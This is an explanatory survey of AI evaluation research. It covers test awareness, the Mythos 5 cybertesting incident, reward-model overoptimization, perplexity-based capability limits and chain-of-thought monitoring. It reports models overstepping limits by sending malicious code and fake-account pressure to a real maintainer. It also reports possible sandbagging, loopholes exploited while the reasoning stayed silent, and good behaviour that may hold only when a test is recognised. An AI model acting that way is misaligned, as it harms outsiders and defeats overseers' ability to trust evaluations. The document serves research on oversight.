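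The low rates in the blackmail scenario would be more reassuring if the suppression had been complete. The researchers checked this with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, suppression substantially reduced the model's awareness of being evaluated, but the awareness remained fairly common even though the model had nearly stopped mentioning it.

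This way of counting can overstate awareness because each token checked is another chance for a false positive. A scan of thousands of voxels found activity in a dead salmon for the same reason. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation on 1 percent of tokens, and these errors were independent, checking 50 tokens per transcript would label $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39 percent, of unaware transcripts as aware. Running the oracle on transcripts from ordinary use would show how much of the remaining awareness is real.

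Anthropic also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested did not significantly change its accuracy on two sets of biology questions. This is some evidence against sandbagging on those questions, though here too the suppression may have been incomplete.

### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests ran under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case,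 it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had referred to its targets as "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. They added up to 16 facts to the summary of earlier progress that the model had been working from, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays for each number of additions.

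Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and even then the model continued in 3 of 25 replays. When the researchers asked the model about the situation in separate trials, about four additions were enough to make it more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

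The added facts changed the model's answers but not its actions, which suggests that an innocent mistake isn't the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favors conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers have such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

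One reason to doubt the result is that the replays were simulated. A model that noticed this could have correctly discounted the added facts while still answering questions as the summary suggested. The researchers think this had little effect on Mythos 5, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it was too aware of the simulation. The gap between answers and actions also depended partly on the question. Six of seven models often said the attack would harm a real person in situations where they went on attacking, but only three showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

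### Newer models that attack less and suspect more

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 varied, simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also examined the models' reasoning for statements that the command results were fabricated and, when a model did not attack, for the main reason it gave.

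| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Called results fabricated | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
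| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | practical barriers |

A good result can mislead for reasons unrelated to awareness. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. The 8 percent for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

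Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, and in 45 percent when asked afterward what the exercise was for. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

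The bounds show how much awareness the second explanation would need. Suppose Mythos 5.1 still had its predecessor's 60 percent tendency to attack and held back only when it recognized a test. If it recognized runs at random, a share $a$ of them, then its observed rate would be

$$0.60\,(1-a) = 0.003 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = 0.995.$$

For test recognition to explain the whole improvement, the model would have had to recognize 99.5 percent of the runs as tests if recognition were unrelated to whether it would have attacked. If it recognized exactly the runs in which it would otherwise have attacked, about 60 percent would be enough. Recognition in fewer runs than that could explain only part of the improvement. The share of runs in which the model voices suspicion is only a minimum for $a$, the share it recognizes, because it can recognize a test without saying so.

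Comparing an older model with a newer one can't settle the question, because training changed their awareness and may also have changed their alignment. Researchers would have to vary awareness within one model. They could suppress it in Opus 5.5 and see whether attacks appear, or tell Mythos 5 that the exercise is a test of alignment and see whether its attacks stop. The first experiment would be more informative about the newer model, provided the suppression worked.

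### Whether awareness voids a good result

Some people conclude from such cases that good results are worthless when the model recognizes the test. A safe model and one that behaves well only when watched would both pass a test they recognize, so passing doesn't make either more likely. Others answer that recognition only widens the margin of error, since models don't recognize every test and don't always change their behavior when they do.

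A model's recognition of tests voids some results but not others. If the model recognises every run as a test and nobody knows how it would otherwise have behaved, the true rate of the tested behaviour could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the result is void. It was reasonable for Apollo to draw no conclusion, because it had seen a great deal of test awareness and had no time to find out how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model recognises 5 percent of runs, discarding the other 95 percent would be a mistake.

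Finding out how recognition affects behavior can also make some of the recognized runs usable. Suppose researchers repeat the 300 recognized runs from the first example while suppressing the model's awareness of the test. If suppression works in all 300 and the model still behaves well every time, then by the rule of three, up to 1 percent of these runs, or 3, could be failures. The upper end of the range drops from 31.4 percent to $(14+3)/1000$, or 1.7 percent. If suppression works in only half of them, the other 150 remain unknown, and the upper end is $(14+3+150)/1000$, or 16.7 percent.

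The claim that awareness only widens the range is correct in principle, but anyone who relies on it has to say how wide the range is. On one set of tests, estimates of Opus 4.6's test awareness differed by a factor of 20, depending on whether researchers counted the tests it mentioned recognising or those it could identify when asked. With the width this uncertain, a clean result on a staged test can't by itself establish that a leading model is safe.

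When a model suspects a test of its alignment, bad results are more reliable evidence than good ones. A model that misbehaves despite its suspicion has shown that it can misbehave, and the suspicion would normally have made it more careful. Bad results are harder to interpret when the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing around it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat this as important evidence of an alignment failure, though a developer might dismiss it as harmless play. This belief can be mistaken, as when Mythos 5 called its targets simulated although they were real. OpenAI found signs that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. Anthropic has described four incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

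GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs but called its results fabricated in 89 percent, so every attack may have happened in a run that it considered fake. The attacks still violated its instructions and show that it will attack outsiders under some conditions. But its attack rate in a setting that it took to be real could be much lower than 32 percent, or higher.

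## Reward models whose errors grow under training

A language model that recognizes a test may behave better until the test ends. But training on a tool's readings changes a model's behavior permanently, and reinforces whatever behavior the tool overrates. This matters most for reward models, which developers build for use in training.

### From comparisons to a target

When developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, they usually assume that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

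$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods favor answers that the reward model overrates, because they select for high scores.

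Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an impressive fabrication that the reward model scores above every honest answer. Someone who uses the reward model to grade a random sample of answers will barely notice, because 99.9 percent of the scores are fine. But best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, so it picks a fabrication whenever the n answers include one. This happens about 1 percent of the time when n is 10, 10 percent when n is 100, 63 percent when n is 1,000, and almost always when n is 5,000. The reward model is equally accurate on ordinary answers in all these cases.

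This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A developer also needs to know how soon that happens and how much damage it does.

### The overoptimization curve

Measuring the damage requires comparing the reward model's scores with people's real preferences at many stages of training, which takes a great many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

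They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For each answer that the optimized model gives, one asks how many times likelier that answer has become, and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the optimized model's answers, so it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ sampling it has a simple formula:

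$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9, and best-of-60,000 about 10. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average gold score is set to zero, then the gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling closely follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

$\alpha$ is the rate at which the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate falls as $d$ grows. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$.

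Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values invented for illustration. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers the score to 0.66, and choosing the best of 24 million would leave the answers no better than unselected ones.

The obvious conclusion is to stop early, and the stopping point doesn't have to be exact because the curve is flat near the top. Stopping 20 percent before or after the best $d$ loses 4 percent of the possible gain. In the example, anything from the best of 34 to the best of 860 stays within that loss. But past the peak the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, so a developer who looks only at the proxy can't tell when the peak has passed. Finding it takes new judgments from whatever the proxy stands for, in practice people.

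Gao and colleagues also showed that the decline is predictable. They chose the formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly forecast the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve fitted better:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The reward curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its original answers than best-of-$n$ sampling does for the same gain, so a stopping point found with one method can't be used for the other.

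These results are from GPT-3 models, but the approach has held up on newer ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula, which also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results and worked for two optimization methods.

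Both experiments leave out errors in human judgment, because they treat the gold model as right by definition. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good, and no curve fitted to their preferences will show the resulting harm. Gao and colleagues also doubted that their models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves may not hold once models can do this, which is a good reason not to extend a curve from a weak model to a strong one.

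### When a high score is mostly error

Why does the gold score fall instead of just leveling off? Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approach this by splitting the proxy reward $U$ into the true value $V$ of an answer and an error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

Suppose first that $V$ and $X$ are independent and follow the same normal distribution with a mean of zero. If an answer has a score of $u$, how good is it on average? Since $V$ and $X$ have identical distributions, neither can be expected to have contributed more than the other, and together they add up to $u$. The expected true value is therefore

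$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

If the variances differ, the fraction is $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$, as Gao and colleagues had already derived. If they are equal, an answer that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, which is still more than the average worth of an answer that scores 8. A developer who knows the two variances can correct the score, but doesn't need to if the goal is only to pick the best answer. The average true value keeps rising however hard the developer selects for $U$.

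The result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which determines how often very large errors occur. A normal distribution has a light tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, so extreme values are far more common. Stock returns are a well-known example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

In both cases in the table, $V$ is normal with a variance of 1. The errors are either normal with the same variance or drawn from Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal curve in the middle but has heavy tails.

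| Proxy score $u$ | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed errors, an error above 10 occurs about once in 1,000 answers, whereas a true value of 10 practically never occurs, so almost every score of 10 must belong to an ordinary answer with a huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error $X$ and the true value $V$ are independent and $X$ has a sufficiently heavier tail than $V$, the expected true value of answers scoring at least $t$ returns to the average for all answers as $t$ grows. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Selecting for extremely high scores then does not improve the answers, and no correction to the scores would help, because among the top answers the score is almost unrelated to quality.

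Developers usually try to limit the effect of reward errors by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence, which is meant to keep the model near its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty also fails when the errors are heavy-tailed. For example, errors might exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A model could then raise its average reward by at least 10 by giving answers with errors above 1,000 in 1 percent of cases, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Giving answers with errors above a million in one case out of 100,000 would achieve the same increase at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. The average reward can therefore rise without limit while the model behaves as before almost all the time and its answers get no better. If the errors were normally distributed, giving answers with errors above 1,000 in 1 percent of cases would require a KL divergence of around 5,000.

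The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case the true value might still rise.

### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether the scores from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed, but a language model seldom writes random tokens.

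Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate, using a method developed for attacks on chatbots. The sequences they found were so unlikely, and their scores so modest, that exploiting them would not be worthwhile. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would raise a model's average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare answers with enormous scores.

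These findings are reassuring about tails, but they make the overoptimization curve harder to explain. In theory, if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, more optimization should keep improving the answers, but Gao and colleagues saw them get worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of the true value, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

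They give a small example of the harm that can arise when a reward model's error depends on an answer's true value. Let the true value $V$ be normal with a variance of 1. For ordinary answers, with $V$ between −1 and 1, the reward model adds a normal error with a variance of 4. It scores all other answers perfectly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But a large error on an ordinary answer is much more common than a truly outstanding answer, so as the score rises, nearly all the answers that reach it have $V$ between −1 and 1.

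Real reward models have similar weaknesses. Gao and colleagues describe one that learns from its training data that longer answers are better. This may be true of the answers people compared, but optimization produces answers longer than any of those, and at some point extra length stops helping or does harm. The size of the error depends on how far the language model has moved from the data used to check the reward model. A low error rate on that data therefore suggests that the reward model can rank ordinary answers, but gives only a rough idea of how reliable it will be as an optimization target. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss were about equally robust to optimization.

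### What the remedies achieve

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The language model's size made little difference to where the peak occurred, though they compared only two sizes.

The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect was like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the settings they used.

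Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization still occurs. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell along the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. The study also tried correcting for answer length, the feature that reward models are best known for overrating. The correction didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse, perhaps because the models had learned to exploit other features as well.

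Retraining deals with the cause more directly. After some optimization, the developer collects new comparisons of the answers the model now gives and trains a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve. If a total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

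The last term is the gain from retraining. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, $\beta d \ln 2$, so going from 8 rounds to 16 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2, though it takes eight times as many new reward models. This is an estimate from the fitted curve, not a measurement, and the pattern can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

An ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models, reduces only the errors that the models don't share. In the normal example, one reward model gives an expected true value of $0.5u$. Averaging four models with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise this to $0.8u$. If half of each model's error variance were common to all four, the expected true value would be $0.62u$, and adding more models could never raise it above $0.67u$. Gao and colleagues mention that reward models tend to be substantially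 correlated, as one would expect of models trained on similar data.

Putting an upper and lower bound on the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart because it removes the enormous scores that let rare exploits raise the average reward substantially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an exploit that appears in 1 percent of answers can raise the average by at most 0.01. A model would have to use the exploit often to gain much, which would make testers more likely to notice it. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a bound can introduce its own error. For example, a trading agent whose reward is capped has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

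In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, such as a check that the final answer is right or that the code passes its tests. This reward is bounded and doesn't depend on what looks good to people. Its remaining errors come from the check itself, as with the overly lenient tests in SWE-Bench Pro. When such tests are used only as a benchmark, they inflate the score by a few points. A model trained on them would be rewarded for some wrong fixes and could learn to produce the kind the tests miss. No program can check whether advice to a grieving person was kind, so such requests still need some model of human preferences.

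### A limit based on perplexity

A measure can become a target even when no one trains a model on it, if companies have a reason to change its reading. This is the issue in a dispute that began in November 2026 over how to limit the capabilities of future AI systems.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. The pretraining loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that loss, and lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

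On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should adopt perplexity as a shared metric. In his view, most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed such limits on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ."

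Perplexity has advantages as a passive measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has outlasted many benchmarks that newer models have saturated. It can also reveal a change of pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because companies now gain so much from using their computers more efficiently.

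Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training setup or the evaluation format, and a cap on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

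Figures support the first drawback. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
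| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities, not an upper one. A limit needs an upper bound, so loss can't be the only basis for one. These figures don't refute Pachocki's proposal, which also mentioned other measurements. Loss can still be used as a warning that a new model will be at least as capable as earlier ones with a similar loss.

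A different objection needs only a correction. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models have the same total loss of 900 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were easy. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text, because each currently uses its own data.

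Deliberate gaming is harder to correct for. Under a limit on loss, a company benefits if its model appears worse at prediction than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expected that developers could easily raise perplexity with hardly any harm to the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agreed that this would be trivial on a known dataset, but thought that most other plausible metrics would be easier to game. Both rejected a limit that applies only to pretraining. Lorica adds that companies could use a pause to find better training methods, so progress would resume from a higher level once the limit was lifted.

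Kaplan would replace the single cap with several measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would include the gains that loss misses. But these measures would become targets too, and a company or a model could deliberately underperform on a capability test. Using several measures makes gaming harder only if one trick doesn't work on all of them, just as an ensemble of reward models helps only with errors that its members don't share. Kaplan also wants external auditors working inside the companies to verify the numbers. Constantin notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't specify a first limit or who would check that companies keep to it. Without a check, each company would report the number used to determine whether it may continue.

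## Monitoring a model through its written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers often have a second language model read it and flag signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only the final result, so a model gains little from making its reasoning look good. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before they did it.

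A model's written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced its answer. Some people stopped trusting the reasoning because of this, while others set out to measure how much a monitor can still detect from it.

### Planting a hint

To test for omissions, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors A. If the model switches to A, they infer that it used the hint and look for an acknowledgment of this in its reasoning.

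The model answered differently without the hint, so the hint affected its answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it is an incomplete account of how the model reached that answer. A mention of the hint doesn't prove that the account is accurate, since the model may have used the hint differently from how it describes.

Anthropic researchers ran such tests in 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Claude's rate was 44 percent lower on hard questions than on easy ones, and R1's was 32 percent lower. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score. The models learned to exploit the loopholes, but on most of the tasks they almost never mentioned doing so in their reasoning.

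A monitor that relied on Claude mentioning a hint would miss three out of four cases in which Claude used one. The researchers concluded that reading the reasoning is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behavior reliably, at least when a model doesn't need written reasoning for the task. They thought it might still help developers notice bad behavior during training and evaluation.

The inference that a model used a hint can also be wrong. In an earlier version of the test, the hint gave the correct answer to a question that the model had just failed. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) examined this version by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints. The model missed 52 questions the first time and got 16 of those (31 percent) right the second time. A model that ignored every hint would therefore have seemed to use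 and conceal the hint on about 31 percent of the questions it had failed. Anthropic's later work corrected for guessing but assumed that a model guesses equally among all the options, whereas a model that has ruled out two of four options will be right half the time.

### Hints that need written work

METR changed the test in two ways. To prevent lucky guesses, it collected 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that the tested model failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer then almost certainly came from the hint. METR also wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. The easiest gave the answer directly. A harder one was an email exchange that required the model to solve a brainteaser and add 4 to the result.

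METR tested which hints needed written reasoning by showing each one to the model separately and demanding an immediate answer. It classed a hint as trivial if the model was right at least 99 percent of the time, and as needing written reasoning if the model was right at most 1 percent of the time. The three kinds of hint METR had copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested.

This distinction matters because of how a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, processes text. As the model produces each token, information moves up through its layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text. A model may still tend to write down the steps of a shorter chain, but it doesn't have to.

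METR also used two standards for judging the reasoning. Suppose the hint is the sum $7 + 8 \times 2$, and the model writes that 8 times 2 is 16 and 16 plus 7 is 23, but doesn't explain where the sum came from. This fails the strict standard because the model hasn't acknowledged the hint, but passes the relaxed standard because a reader can see every major step.

Models were unreliable by the strict standard even on complex hints, but by the relaxed standard they almost never failed when a hint required written work. METR examined 21,272 responses involving such hints from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, and found three that plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem instead of using the hint.

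METR then tested detection directly by giving OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's reasoning and answer, but not the hint, and asking whether the model had used one. The detector had a sensitivity of 99.3 percent and a specificity of 96.2 percent. Its average sensitivity was about 99 percent even for trivial hints, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the reasoning doesn't show how to solve it.

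These figures come from favorable conditions. Models had often ignored the hints, so METR instructed them to use the hints, which gave them little reason to hide that they had done so. The cases without hints also used easier problems, which the model could sometimes solve by itself. Some of the detector's accuracy may therefore have come from telling hard problems from easier ones, whereas a monitor in real use has to find misbehavior among similar tasks. Where misbehavior is rare, false flags would far outnumber correct ones even at this specificity. METR says it didn't design the study to show whether developers can rely on written reasoning in real use.

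METR's experiments and Anthropic's are compatible. Anthropic found that models often fail to mention a hint they can use without written work. METR found that models show their steps when they need to write them down to use the hint. Researchers still disagree about which kind of hint dangerous behavior resembles. METR expects that a model would need written reasoning to plan sabotage, but not to flatter a user or take a job applicant's race into account. Korbak and colleagues think many of the gravest risks require long reasoning, but call it an open question whether all do.

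### From a true account to enough to detect misbehavior

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay circulating by October 2024, had already argued that people concluded too much from earlier studies of this kind. Researchers can't check whether the written reasoning matches a model's real reasoning, because nobody knows what the real reasoning is. The studies instead tested whether the answer depended on anything besides the written text.

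Whether a model's answer depends on its written explanation is a different question from whether the explanation is accurate. On an easy question, a model may know the answer at once and then write an accurate explanation. It would fail a test of dependence even though its explanation is true. A model can also pass the test when its answer depends on the text in a way that the text doesn't make clear.

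In some experiments, researchers altered a model's reasoning and let the model finish. The essay illustrates this with a machine that takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and releases you just before you name the main language of Paris. If you say "French," you contradict what the machine made you say, and the experimenter records you as unfaithful. Larger models did worse on such tests, but they also know more answers without reasoning, so this need not mean that they were more deceptive.

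The essay also points out that people leave things out when they explain their decisions, and nobody concludes that their explanations are worthless. This is a good reply to someone who expects a complete account, but a weaker one to someone looking for misbehavior, because the omitted factor may be the one that matters. For example, if an official gives five sound reasons for awarding a contract but leaves out the bribe, the explanation is mostly accurate but useless to an auditor.

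Researchers have since distinguished faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning describes the computation that produced the answer, from monitorability, which is whether a reader can use the reasoning to detect what the model is doing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and skips the step $2 \times 2 = 4$. The reasoning is not fully faithful, but any monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. Reasoning can also contain all the relevant information but be useless for monitoring because the monitor can't understand it.

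A safety monitor is meant to detect misbehavior, and experiments could still refute the narrower claim of monitorability by showing that monitors miss most of it. But someone who accepts only monitorability can't treat the reasoning as a reliable record of why a model acted. They also can't treat innocent-looking reasoning as strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful part without writing anything, as Korbak and colleagues warn.

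### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The narrower claim needs its own measurements. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations for this, spanning 24 environments. Intervention tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests use tasks where a program can establish what the model did, such as whether it cheated on a coding task, and check whether the monitor can tell too.

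The main score is the product of the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains. OpenAI calls it g-mean². With $s$ for sensitivity and $t$ for specificity, it is related to Youden's $J$ by

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = s\,t = \underbrace{(s+t-1)}_{J} + (1-s)(1-t).$$

A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero, so it scores zero. But a monitor that flags half of all cases at random has $s = t = 0.5$ and scores 0.25, although its $J$ is zero. A monitor can therefore score 0.25 without using the reasoning at all. The two measures nearly agree for accurate monitors, and METR's detector would score about 0.955 on both.

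OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, though OpenAI cautioned that larger ones might. A smaller model that reasons for longer could nearly match a larger one while being easier to monitor, and OpenAI calls the extra computing or lost capability a monitorability tax. Scores on one test of sycophancy were very low, which fits METR's expectation that simple behaviors may leave little trace in the reasoning.

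Calculating sensitivity is harder for the intervention tests, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model answers B 30 percent of the time without a hint and 60 percent of the time with a hint toward B. Some of those answers would have been B anyway. The hint must have caused at least

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.60} = 50\%$$

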